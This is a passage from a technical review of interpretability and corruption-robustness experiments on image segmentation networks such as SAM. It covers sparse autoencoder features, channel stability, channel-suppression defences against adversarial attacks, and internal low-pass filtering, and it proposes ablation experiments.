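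The size of the SAE seems to matter. In Li's earlier test on layer 11 of DINOv2, 41% of the pairs passed with SAEs of 6,144 features, compared with 70% for SAEs half that size. More training data might also make the features more reproducible, although these results can't show that. Each SAE was trained on 4,000 images, or roughly a million vectors, while Stevens and colleagues used 100 million.

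The original ablation is still valid after a failed pair, because subtracting that direction did change the output. But the failure weakens the claim that the network itself has a "sand" feature, rather than one SAE having found a direction that works on sand. Channels don't have this problem, because channel 19 of a given SAM encoder is the same for every researcher.

Checking a feature against a second SAE takes fairly little compute once that SAE exists. Li found that comparing what the two features add at the edited layer, without running the later layers, predicts whether a pair will pass, and the predictions were wrong for 23 to 34 of every 2,560 pairs. One pair that agreed closely at the edited layer kept failing at the output on new images.

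### Choosing which features to remove

With thousands of features to choose from, researchers often start with those most active when the behaviour of interest occurs. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that this activity is a poor predictor of what an intervention will do. They tested only language models (GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1).

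If two channels always have the same value and the output depends only on channel 2, the output correlates just as strongly with channel 1, but changing channel 1 alone does nothing. Observing more examples can't show which channel the output depends on, because the channels never differ. The experimenter has to change one of them or compute the gradient.

In one example, Gemma completes the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a correlation-type method ranked first had almost no effect on the probability of "Turkish". Ablating the feature it ranked 23rd raised that probability from 34.9% to 40.3%.

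Guo and colleagues compared gradients with a linear prediction fitted to the features' normal activity. For single-feature ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model, and the linear prediction in 17–35%. The linear prediction scored below 50% partly because it used only the last position in the text. It therefore predicted no change for features active only at earlier positions, and they counted that as a mistake.

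The selection method also affected which features would be removed. On new prompts, groups of features selected by gradient had larger average effects than groups selected by correlation, for every model and task. The more elaborate method from the Turkish example did better than gradients on one of the four models.

These percentages may not apply to images, but Melander and colleagues saw something similar in ResNet-50, where selecting channels by contribution worked better than selecting them by activity. Sharma chose the eight features for their activity and appearance, which may be why their effects were small. For SAM, a single backward pass through the decoder could estimate the effect of every SAE feature on one mask, and the experimenter could then ablate the few hundred with the largest estimates.

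### Sparse autoencoders and SAM

There seems to be no published SAE trained on the image features of SAM, SAM 2 or SAM 3. *SegCompass* (2026) combines SAM's image encoder with an SAE, but the SAE takes as input the tokens of a language model that reasons about the user's request. Removing one of its features would therefore test how the system interprets the request, not how SAM represents the image.

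*Med-SegLens* (2026) applies SAEs to two other types of segmentation network, U-Net and SegFormer. On brain scans, each kind of tumour or tissue had several features, which differed in location, shape and size. If SAM's features divide objects similarly, removing one may leave enough others to produce the mask. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) covers CT and MRI scans and scores each feature's name against a chance baseline, which would help guard against labels like "semantic channel". In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), SAE features from the encoder DINOv3 matched labelled regions of ADE20K better than simpler decompositions did on almost all measures. A good match shows that a feature is active in the right place, but not that the output depends on it.

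An SAE for SAM looks practical. Each photograph provides 4,096 vectors of 256 numbers, so about 24,000 photographs would give the 100 million vectors that Stevens and colleagues used. Ablating each of 8,192 features for a single prompt would take about seven minutes at 50 milliseconds per decoder run, and less if the experimenter skipped inactive features. The experimenter should compare the results with those for the 256 plain channels. The SAE would be worth training if removing a few features changed the logits inside the mask much more than removing the same amount of activity from the best channels.

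## Separating robust from fragile features

Ablating a channel or an SAE feature shows whether a network depends on it for a given image, but not whether the feature would change if the image were noisy or foggy. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured how much each channel of an image classifier changes when the image is corrupted. They then zeroed either the stable channels or the unstable ones and compared how well the two reduced networks classified corrupted images.

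### Measuring stability

Suppose that $x$ is a clean image and $h(x)$ is a corrupted copy, and that channel $k$ has the map $z_k$ for the clean image and $\hat{z}_k$ for the copy. The measure divides the change in the channel by the change in the image:

$$r_k = \frac{\lVert z_k - \hat{z}_k \rVert}{\lVert x - h(x) \rVert}.$$

The double bars mean the size of a grid of numbers, calculated as the square root of the sum of their squares. Yang and colleagues call a feature "γ-robust" to a corruption if $r_k$ is below a chosen threshold γ. A channel is γ-robust if its average $r_k$ over many images is below γ.

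Take a row of four pixels and two channels. Channel A averages each pixel with its left neighbour, and channel B subtracts the left neighbour from each pixel. (Both skip the first pixel.) The noise adds and subtracts 1 in turn, and a crude haze adds 2 everywhere:

| Image | Pixels | Channel A | Channel B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 2, 4, 6 | 0, 4, 0 |
| Noise | 3, 1, 7, 5 | 2, 4, 6 | −2, 6, −2 |
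| Haze | 4, 4, 8, 8 | 4, 6, 8 | 0, 4, 0 |

The noise changes the image by 2 and channel B by about 3.46, so B's ratio is 1.73, while A's is 0. The haze changes the image by 4 and channel A by 3.46, so A's ratio is 0.87 and B's is 0. With a threshold of 0.5, A is robust to noise but not to haze, and B is robust to haze but not to noise. A channel is therefore robust only with respect to a particular corruption. (Real fog also lowers the contrast, which would change B too.)

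The ratio does not measure whether a channel is useful, so a channel that is always zero gets a perfect score. Yang and colleagues note that they deliberately left a feature's effect on predictions out of their definition, and they test that effect separately.

Another problem is that the ratio depends on a channel's scale. Halving a channel's values and doubling the weights applied to them would leave the network's output unchanged but halve the ratio. The paper uses a "normalized" norm without explaining the normalisation, so it isn't clear whether this corrects for scale.

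In a trained ResNet-18, the share of robust features fell from early to late layers at any given threshold. The pattern was similar for 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise and fog. Yang and colleagues conclude that later features are more easily disturbed. But if the normalisation doesn't remove differences in scale, some of the trend could come from some layers having larger values.

### Keeping half of the channels

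To find out whether stable channels make a network more robust, Yang and colleagues ran an ablation experiment on ResNet-18:

1. Choose a corruption and compute the average ratio of every channel in the stem, the network's first stage.
2. Split the channels into the more stable half and the less stable half. ResNet-18's stem has 64 channels, so each half has 32.
3. Keep one half active and set the other to zero.
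4. Train a new linear classifier on the network's final features, using clean images.
5. Measure accuracy on clean and on corrupted images, and subtract:

$$\text{robustness gap} = \text{accuracy on clean images} - \text{accuracy on corrupted images}.$$

They repeated this with the network cut off after the stem and at two later points, each time with a new classifier on the last remaining layer. The 15 corruptions are the ones in ImageNet-C, a standard set of damaged ImageNet photographs. They are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, pixelation, JPEG compression, elastic distortion, and changes in brightness and contrast.

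The gap was smaller at all four depths when the stable half was active, and the advantage held across the 15 corruptions. Yang and colleagues present these results only as graphs. They also found that the loss rose less steeply around clean images with the stable half active. They conclude that the full model's robustness is "functionally dependent" on how common robust features are.

### Does the original network use the stable channels?

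The new classifier in step 4 makes this conclusion less certain. Suppose a stable channel and a fragile channel both identify the object, but the original classifier reads only the fragile one. Zeroing the fragile channel would reduce the original classifier to chance performance, but a newly trained classifier could read the stable channel and do well on both clean and corrupted images. The small gap in performance between the two sets of images would correctly show that the stable channel can support robust classification, even though the original network never used that channel.

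Meyes and colleagues had a similar problem when retraining restored most of the accuracy lost by removing filters. Here, training affects only the final classifier, so it can restore less. The shortened networks need a new classifier because they have none, but the full network already has one. Running the test with that classifier as well would show which half the original model depends on.

The two halves have the same number of channels, but the procedure doesn't ensure that they have the same clean accuracy, and Yang and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for each half. This matters because a weak classifier can have a small gap between clean and corrupted accuracy, and one that always guesses at random has no gap. In a made-up example, the network might score 40% on clean images and 25% on corrupted ones with the stable half, and 60% and 38% with the fragile half. The stable half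 has the smaller gap, 15 points against 22, but the fragile half is more accurate on both kinds of image.

The experiment is also partly circular. Step 2 picks the channels that change least under a corruption, so the later layers receive an input that changes less, and a steadier output is almost expected. Higher accuracy on corrupted images would be more informative, because a half that had lost too much information couldn't achieve it.

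A control using random halves of the channels would show whether the stable half does better than an ordinary mixture or the fragile half does worse. It would also help to match the halves by total activity.

### Training with the stable half

Yang and colleagues turned the finding into a training method called Suppress and Diversify:

1. At five points early in training, run the stem on clean images and on copies with added noise and altered contrast.
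2. Score the stem by how similar its outputs are for the two sets, plus a bonus that grows as training goes on. Keep the best-scoring version.
3. Keep the most stable half of that version's filters.
4. Replace the other half with altered copies of the stable ones. The method shuffles each copied filter's input channels and then flips or transposes it.
5. Freeze the new stem and train the rest of the network as usual.

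The bonus in step 2 is meant to favour features that distinguish classes well, because features tend to get better at this during training. But the bonus depends only on how far training has progressed, so the score doesn't directly measure whether a filter is useful. Step 4 resembles the channel search that Long and colleagues ran on SAM, except that the network can adapt to the copies because most of its training is still to come.

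The method adds about a third of a second to the epochs in which it runs, compared with 38 minutes for a normal epoch of ResNet-50, and nothing when the finished network is in use. The table shows some of its results, as accuracy for ResNet-18 and mIoU for the segmentation networks, all in percent:

| Network and dataset | Clean, normal training | Clean, new method | Corrupted, normal training | Corrupted, new method |
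|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.2 | 68.6 | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| DeepLabV3+, Cityscapes | 78.6 | 77.9 | 36.2 | 39.2 |
| PSPNet, VOC | 75.9 | 76.0 | 44.5 | 47.4 |
| Mask2Former, ADE20K | 47.2 | 46.4 | 25.2 | 29.2 |
| Mask2Former, Cityscapes | 79.3 | 77.3 | 40.8 | 47.1 |

All eight segmentation networks improved by between 1.4 and 6.3 points on every corrupted dataset they were tested on, though their scores on clean images usually fell slightly. The gains were less reliable in real bad weather. On ACDC, a set of street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, four of the six networks tested changed by 0.3 points or less on average. The other two, PSPNet and GCNet, gained 1.6 and 3.8 points.

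The method's effect also depended on the type of corruption. In a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe, it reduced errors for 12 of the 15 corruptions, especially noise and pixelation, but increased them for snow, fog and brightness. One possible reason, suggested by the toy example, is that the method selects filters partly for their stability under noise, and such filters may be sensitive to haze. But MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt improved on all three of these corruptions, so this can't be the whole explanation.

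These results are better evidence than the zeroing experiment that early filters affect robustness, because the method changes the filters and then directly measures accuracy on corrupted images. When Yang and colleagues repeated the ResNet-18 training with eight random seeds, accuracy on corrupted images ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, compared with 32.9% for the normal network.

It is harder to say which part of the method is responsible for the gain. Picking the best-scoring stem without copying any filters raised accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.6 points, much less than the spread between seeds. Copying the stable filters and adding random noise to their weights worked about as well as flipping them (35.5% and 35.6%). Freezing the new filters doesn't seem essential, because the gain remained when they kept learning.

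Yang and colleagues did not compare their method with a network that keeps a random half of the filters, or the fragile half, and fills the rest of the stem in the same way. If such a network did just as well, the benefit would come from having similar filters in the stem, not from their stability. The method also made ResNet-18 worse when applied to the last stage, with accuracy of 30.6% on corrupted images and 66.5% on clean ones. Yang and colleagues think fragile features have to be stopped before they spread through the network, but late layers may also suffer more from being frozen early in training.

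*AR2* (2025) repairs a classifier after training. It alternates ordinary fine-tuning with teaching the network to produce the same class activation map for a clean image and its corrupted copy. This makes the maps more stable, but it doesn't identify channels to keep or remove.

### Suppressing channels to stop attacks

Researchers had already tried suppressing channels to defend networks against adversarial attacks, though not against noise or weather. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) found that attacked images raise activity in many channels, including ones that natural images rarely activate. (Bau and colleagues had seen an attack activate channels for objects that weren't in the picture.) Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, reduced overall activity but left some of the rarely used channels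 active.

Bai and colleagues' method, CAS, adds a small classifier inside the network that predicts the image's class from each channel's average activity. CAS then multiplies each channel by the classifier's weight for the predicted class, so channels that contribute little to that class get small weights. They reported better accuracy on both attacked and natural images. The gain on attacked images disappeared when they kept the classifier but didn't reweight the channels.

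The design gives an attacker a second target, the small classifier. If the attack fools it, CAS strengthens the channels for the wrong class. *CIFS* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested this by letting the attacker choose how much to aim at the small classifiers and how much at the final output. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The step counts refer to the PGD attack, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the network's loss. AutoAttack is a standard collection of strong attacks.

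| Tested by | Attack | Adversarial training only (%) | With CAS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 46.50 | 48.88 |
| Bai and colleagues | NAttack, which only queries the network | 45.05 | 83.32 |
| Yan and colleagues | PGD, 20 steps | 46.62 | 45.29 |
| Yan and colleagues | PGD, 100 steps | 44.72 | 43.22 |
| Yan and colleagues | AutoAttack (two of its attacks) | 44.00 | 42.70 |

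When the 100-step attack ignored the small classifiers, it failed: the CAS network was right on 88.24% of the attacked images, more than its 86.73% on natural ones. When the attack aimed only at one of the small classifiers, accuracy fell to 43.22%, slightly below that of the network without CAS. CAS had mostly made the network harder to attack by methods that ignore the small classifiers.

Yan and colleagues were promoting a competing method and seem to have put CAS in two places in the network, while Bai and colleagues mostly got their best results with it in one. Bai and colleagues also attacked the small classifier directly and still found a gain of 1.5 points. So it isn't certain that CAS does harm, but the very large gains, such as the one against NAttack, shouldn't be trusted as reported. *FACM* (2022), which also proposes a rival defence, lists an accuracy of only 0.48% for a network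 with CAS under one of its attacks.

Yan and colleagues' method uses gradients to find channels that count against the most likely classes, then suppresses them. At the end of training, it raised accuracy under the 100-step attack from 44.72% to 48.70%. But at each network's best point during training, accuracy was 49.47% without the method and 49.76% with it. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing a decline late in training.

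Noise and fog aren't designed to exploit a network's weak points, so these failures don't carry over directly to corrupted images. Suppress and Diversify also has no component that selects channels at inference. Still, CAS shows that suppressing a channel that looks redundant can appear to help without making the network more robust.

### One photograph, clean and corrupted

For SAM, the corresponding experiment would rank the channels of the image embedding on a clean photograph and on a corrupted copy, using the same prompt. No such experiment seems to have been published for SAM or any other promptable segmentation model. The closest is the channel copying by Long and colleagues, which selects channels that suit a dataset rather than comparing two versions of one image.

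*RobustSAM* (2024) describes a version of SAM trained to suppress the effects of image degradation. In the original SAM, mask features from images with the same type of degradation tended to cluster together, and in RobustSAM the clusters overlapped much more. SAM's features therefore carry information about the degradation, but a plot of clusters can't show which channels carry it or whether it affects the mask.

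The experiment could go as follows:

1. Encode the clean photograph and the corrupted copy, and store both embeddings.
2. Run the decoder on both with the same prompt and store the masks and logits.
3. Ablate each channel in the clean embedding, then in the corrupted one, and rank the channels by effect in both cases.
4. Start again from the corrupted embedding and replace one channel at a time with its clean version. Record how much closer the mask gets to the clean one.

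Step 4 is necessary because the two rankings can agree even though the corruption has ruined an important channel. In the earlier four-pixel example, prompt A gives channel 1 four times the weight of channel 2, and prompt B does the reverse. Suppose that a corruption changes channel 1 from (2, 2, 0, 0) to (2, 0.5, 0, 0) and channel 2 from (0, 1, 2, 0) to (0, 1, 2, 3):

| Embedding | Mask A | IoU with clean mask A | Mask B | IoU with clean mask B |
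|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 1 0 0 0 | 0.5 | 0 1 1 1 | 0.67 |
| Corrupted, channel 1 restored | 1 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 1 1 1 | 0.67 |
| Corrupted, channel 2 restored | 1 0 0 0 | 0.5 | 0 1 1 0 | 1 |

The corruption changes channel 2 twice as much as channel 1, so channel 2 would count as more fragile under the stability measure. But whether a fragile channel harms the mask depends on what the user clicked. Under prompt A, restoring channel 1 repairs the mask completely and restoring channel 2 doesn't help, while under prompt B the reverse is true.

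Under prompt A, zeroing channel 1 removes the whole mask in both the clean and corrupted embeddings, and zeroing channel 2 changes neither mask. The channels therefore rank the same for both images, even though the corruption removes half of the mask's pixels. Comparing the rankings alone would miss this loss.

The rankings show whether the decoder relies on other channels when the image is corrupted. *Feature Collapse Under Corruption*, an ICML 2026 paper, claims that corruption makes a network's predictions depend on a small subset of fragile features. If this is true of SAM, a few channels should account for a larger share of the total ablation effect in the corrupted embedding than in the clean one, and restoring those channels should repair much of the mask.

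Some differences between the rankings will be meaningless, because many of the 256 channels probably have effects close to zero and even slight noise could reorder them. A sensible baseline is the difference between the rankings from two corrupted copies of the image with the same amount of noise but different random values. The clean image's ranking should differ from the corrupted rankings by clearly more than this baseline before anyone concludes that SAM uses different channels when the image is corrupted.

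The corruption should also be mild enough for SAM to find the same object. *RobustMedSAM* (2026) reports that SAM tends to break masks into pieces or miss parts of the object when a medical image is degraded. If SAM segments a different object in the corrupted copy, the feature ranking for that copy describes the wrong object. Measuring the average logit over the clean mask's pixels for both embeddings partly avoids this problem. If the corruption moves the object, as elastic distortion does, the clean mask has to be transformed in the same way.

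It makes sense to test each corruption separately and keep the results for individual images. *GaRA-SAM* (2025) adapted SAM to degraded images by adding small trainable modules, and the best module size varied with the corruption. Choosing the size for each corruption helped moderately, and choosing it for each image helped much more, although both choices used the ground truth.

For one photograph, one prompt and all 15 corruptions, the experiment takes 16 encoder runs and 7,952 decoder runs. At 50 milliseconds each, the decoder runs take less than seven minutes in total. A larger study could use some photographs to choose which channels to suppress or restore, and others to measure the effect.

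*ROSE-SAM3* (2026) did something similar with text prompts for satellite and aerial images. It selected prompts on clean images and used the same ones under six corruptions. With Gaussian noise, the average mIoU over eight datasets was 52.4%, versus 48.4% for the next best method. However, the added prompts couldn't restore thin structures that the corruption had erased. Similarly, suppressing a misleading channel may improve a mask, but it can't restore detail that never reached the embedding.

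## Removing fine detail inside segmentation networks

Blurring an image removes fine detail before it reaches a network, but an experimenter can also feed in a sharp image and remove the detail from the network's channels. In *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation*, Kashyap (2026) did this to three medical segmentation networks. On polyp images, one network's Dice score fell from 0.960 to zero. Filtering the input image at the same nominal setting lowered that network's score by only a fifth.

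### Spatial frequency and the low-pass filter

Spatial frequency measures how quickly values alternate across a grid. A wave that goes from high to low and back over eight cells has a frequency of 1/8, or 0.125 cycles per cell. The highest frequency along a row is 0.5, where the values alternate from one cell to the next. Broad, smooth regions consist mostly of low frequencies, while thin lines, sharp edges and fine textures also contain high frequencies.

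The Fourier transform, written $\mathcal{F}$, turns a channel into a list of waves and their strengths. A low-pass filter sets the strength of every wave above a cutoff $\rho$ to zero and adds the remaining waves back together. If $m_\rho$ is 1 for frequencies up to the cutoff and 0 above it, channel $A^k$ becomes

$$\tilde{A}^k = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(m_\rho \cdot \mathcal{F}(A^k)\big).$$

Here is the effect on three rows of eight cells, with a cutoff of 0.25 cycles per cell:

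```
               original           filtered

broad object   0 0 8 8 8 8 0 0    -0.8  2.0  6.0  8.8  8.8  6.0  2.0 -0.8
thin line      0 0 0 8 0 0 0 0    -0.4 -1.0  2.4  5.0  2.4 -1.0 -0.4  1.0
fine stripes   8 0 8 0 8 0 8 0     4.0  4.0  4.0  4.0  4.0  4.0  4.0  4.0
```

The filter replaces the stripes with their average, spreads out the line, and turns the object's edges into ramps. It also adds artifacts, such as negative values and a faint bump four cells from the line.

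This is a partial ablation because the filter removes the fine detail from every channel and keeps the coarse part. With a cutoff close to zero, only the constant component is left, so the filter replaces each channel with its average over the image. This is a one-image version of mean ablation.

### Polyps and skin lesions

All three networks have an encoder that produces coarser and coarser grids, a decoder that enlarges them again, and skip connections that carry the encoder's finer grids to the decoder. ResNet50-UNet is convolutional, Swin-UNETR has a transformer encoder, and VM-UNet uses blocks from the same family as Vision Mamba. Kashyap tested one version of each network on 62 colonoscopy frames showing polyps from the CVC-ClinicDB dataset, and another version on 260 photographs of skin lesions from ISIC2018. None of these images had been used to train or choose the models.

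In the main experiment, Kashyap filtered the feature maps throughout each finished network with a cutoff of 0.25 and left the weights unchanged. The table shows the loss as a percentage of the original Dice score. The last column is for filtering the input image instead:

| Network | Polyps, filter inside | Skin lesions, filter inside | Polyps, filter on the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-UNet | 100 | 9.4 | 20.0 |
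| VM-UNet | 73.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 |
| Swin-UNETR | 30.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Every network's Dice score dropped far more on polyps than on skin lesions. The 95% confidence intervals for the difference in average drop are 0.80 to 0.84 for ResNet50-UNet, 0.54 to 0.67 for VM-UNet and 0.24 to 0.36 for Swin-UNETR, so an unlucky choice of test images can't plausibly explain it.

However, the experiments differ in more than the subject of the images. The models were trained on 489 images of polyps and 2,075 of skin lesions. ResNet50-UNet's inputs were scaled differently for the two datasets. The two versions of VM-UNet came from different implementations, whose features had an average similarity of only 0.906. Swin-UNETR is the best comparison because Kashyap lists no such difference for it, and its losses are still 30.9% and 0.6%.

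In an older experiment, the effect of losing detail on accuracy also depended on the dataset. Chen, Chiu and Wu (2020), in *Spectral Analysis for Semantic Segmentation with Applications on Feature Truncation*, shrank the feature maps in the decoder of DeepLab v3+ from 129 to 65 cells on each side. mIoU fell by 0.5% of its original value on everyday photographs and 0.7% on satellite images, but by 7.4% on street scenes. They attribute the difference to high frequencies, which contribute a larger share of the training loss for street scenes.

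That explanation doesn't obviously work for polyps and skin lesions, because both are usually single rounded shapes. One untested possibility is that a lesion is dark enough for the network to find it by colour, while a polyp looks so much like the surrounding tissue that the network has to use texture and faint edges.

### Where the networks are most sensitive

Kashyap also filtered one stage at a time in two of the networks. The table gives the stage where this did the most damage:

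| Network and dataset | Most sensitive stage | Fall in Dice |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50-UNet, polyps | Encoder, 2nd of 4 | 0.537 |
| ResNet50-UNet, skin lesions | Encoder, 3rd of 4 | 0.040 |
| VM-UNet, polyps | Encoder, 2nd of 4 | 0.190 |
| VM-UNet, skin lesions | Encoder, 1st of 4 | 0.010 |

In every case, the most sensitive stage is in the early or middle encoder, so sensitivity doesn't simply grow with depth. The sizes of the drops are comparable only within a network, because a stage makes up a different share of each network. VM-UNet's drop of 0.010 on skin lesions is too small to show much about where it is most sensitive.

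No single stage accounts for the whole collapse on polyps. In ResNet50-UNet, filtering the most sensitive stage lowered the score by 0.537, compared with 0.960 for filtering every stage. The damage may build up from layer to layer, or the skip connections may supply detail that one stage has lost. Filtering stages one at a time can't distinguish these explanations, and the same limitation applies to channels that can substitute for each other.

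### Why filtering the image does less damage

Kashyap's main finding on robustness is that a network can perform well on a filtered image and still fail when the same filter is applied to its internal features. Fourier augmentation, which changes the frequency content of the training images, cut VM-UNet's performance loss on filtered polyp images from 6.2% to 1.1%, but its loss from internal filtering stayed at 73.2%.

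The toy rows suggest a reason. A layer that marks every value above 4 in the filtered row for the broad object recovers exactly the four original cells, so a network's early layers can rebuild a sharp outline from a blurred image. Filtering every layer blurs each rebuilt outline again. Training on altered images exposes the network to blurred inputs, but not to layers whose own output is blurred.

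SAM's features also don't simply copy the frequencies of the image. In *FSANet*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) passed 250 clean and degraded images through SAM's frozen encoder. When blur removed high frequencies from the image, the features tended to lose them too (a correlation of 0.56). When noise added high frequencies, the encoder removed most of them (a correlation of −0.81). A test on input images therefore can't replace a test on features.

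Still, the two filters in Kashyap's comparison aren't equally strong. ResNet50-UNet's encoder has grids of 64, 32, 16 and 8 cells across for an image of 256 pixels. If the cutoff of 0.25 means cycles per cell, the filter removes patterns that repeat in less than four cells:

| Grid (cells across) | Shortest pattern that survives (image pixels) |
|---|---|
| 256 (the image) | 4 |
| 64 | 16 |
| 32 | 32 |
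| 16 | 64 |
| 8 | 128 |

On the coarsest grid, the filter removes every pattern that repeats in less than half the width of the image, which can include the polyp itself as well as fine detail. (Kashyap doesn't define the unit of the cutoff. If 0.25 is a fraction of the highest frequency, these lengths double.) The comparison would be fairer if the filter removed the same lengths everywhere. To remove patterns shorter than 16 pixels, for example, the cutoff would be 0.0625 for the image and 0.25 for the 64-cell grid, and the coarser grids would need almost no filtering. The gap between internal and input filtering might then be much smaller.

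### Missing detail or unfamiliar activity

The collapse may mean that the networks need fine detail to find a polyp. *BlurNet* (2019), an earlier study of image classifiers, is consistent with this. It found that low-pass filters in the higher layers reduced accuracy, and attributed the drop to the high-frequency information those layers naturally contain.

The other reading is that the filter produced activity unlike any the later layers had received in training, which is the usual objection to ablation. A Dice score of exactly zero makes this more likely. For a circular polyp 60 pixels wide, a predicted outline 4 pixels too far in all the way round would still score about 0.86. Even a mask covering the whole frame would score above zero. The masks must therefore have been empty or have missed the polyps completely, which looks more like a general failure of the network than a loss of edge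 detail. Perhaps the filter lowered all the logits but left them higher in the polyp than around it. Kashyap reports only Dice scores, but the logits would be easy to check.

The negative values in the toy rows are another possible cause. Each ResNet block ends in a ReLU, so the next block never receives negative numbers during training, but it can after filtering. Negative outputs are normal in transformer and Mamba blocks. This fits the results on polyps, where ResNet50-UNet lost the most, though VM-UNet lost slightly more on skin lesions.

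Kashyap also tested a simpler predictor of fragility, the share of a network's activity that is in high frequencies. On polyps at a resolution of 16 by 16, high frequencies held 7.1% of the energy in ResNet50-UNet, 10.2% in VM-UNet and 10.7% in Swin-UNETR, and networks with smaller shares were more fragile. With only three networks, this exact ordering would occur by chance one time in six. On skin lesions the shares were 5.1%, 6.3% and 9.3%, but they no longer predicted the order of fragility, so Kashyap treats the link as a hypothesis.

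The pattern across datasets is the opposite of the pattern across networks. All three networks had more high-frequency energy on polyps than on skin lesions, and all three lost more on polyps. Energy is also a doubtful measure of importance. In an example image from *FGD2HF* (2026), high frequencies hold only 1.35% of the energy but contain important cues about boundaries.

### Training with the filter in place

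Training the same networks with the filter already in place, at the same layers and cutoff, would be a control that separates the two readings. If they still couldn't find polyps, the task would need the missing detail. If they segmented polyps well, the detail would be dispensable, and the collapse would have come from filtering networks that had been trained without the filter.

Nobody seems to have done this with Kashyap's networks, but *Spatial Frequency Modulation for Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared street-scene networks with and without built-in low-pass filters. The filters act just before the network shrinks its grid, to prevent aliasing, in which fine patterns turn into false coarse ones. For example, keeping every second value of the fine stripes gives 8 8 8 8, which looks like a solid object. Filtering first gives 4 4 4 4.

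| Network | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|
| UPerNet with ResNet-50, no filter | 78.1 |
| With Blur | 78.8 |
| With AdaBlur, which adapts the blur | 78.9 |
| With FLC, which cuts off frequencies | 78.6 |
| With the method of Chen, Fu and colleagues | 79.5 |

All three filters were associated with a slight gain in accuracy. A segmentation network can therefore work well with a low-pass filter inside, at least if it is trained with one. *Instance Segmentation in the Dark* (2023) similarly found that low-pass filters in the downsampling steps improved segmentation in low light, because they reduced how much noise disturbed the features.

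The last row of the table suggests that fine detail still helps. The method of Chen, Fu and colleagues samples detailed areas more densely instead of deleting high frequencies. This stretches the detail so that it survives the shrinking, and the method reverses the stretching later. It beat the best filter by 0.6 points. That gain is small compared with the loss of an entire mask, but the two results are only loosely comparable. A filter before a shrinking step mostly removes detail that the smaller grid couldn't represent anyway, whereas Kashyap filtered feature maps throughout the network.

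Two recent designs with trained frequency filters are weaker evidence. *S2M-Net* (Chowdhury and Sabrin, 2026) reports a Dice score of 96.12% on polyps for a network with an internal branch that keeps only the lowest frequencies. But the unfiltered features bypass this branch and join its output, so fine detail still gets through. The learned filter that Wang and colleagues added to SAM also has an unfiltered path around it.

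As with the pruned filters of Meyes and colleagues, retraining can't show what the finished network uses. To test that, an experimenter could keep the coarse part of each channel and add the fine part from another image. The later layers would then receive a normal amount of fine detail, but it would be unrelated to the polyp. If the masks recovered, the unnatural smoothness must have caused the collapse. A failure to recover would be harder to interpret, since the foreign detail might itself cause errors.

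Kashyap's numbers are provisional because they come from a single-author preprint from August 2026, and every training experiment used one random seed. The confidence intervals cover variation between test images, not between training runs, so retraining could change the ranking of the three networks. VM-UNet's internal loss was also 73.2% both with and without Fourier augmentation, which is odd because two separately trained networks would rarely agree to a tenth of a point. The code is public, so others can check this.

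### The same filter on SAM's embedding

The experiment would be convenient to repeat on SAM's embedding, because filtering it once before the decoder avoids the build-up over many layers. Each cell of the 64 by 64 grid is 16 pixels wide in the rescaled photograph, so a cutoff of 0.25 cycles per cell would remove patterns that repeat in less than 64 pixels. SAM 2's skip connections would need the same filter.

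Filtering one channel at a time would show which part of each channel the mask depends on. If replacing a channel with its average ruins the mask but filtering it leaves the mask intact, the decoder needs only that channel's coarse pattern. This would directly test the blurred channels that Long and colleagues called redundant. Filtering and averaging each of the 256 channels separately takes 513 decoder runs per prompt, including the original, or about 26 seconds at 50 milliseconds per run.
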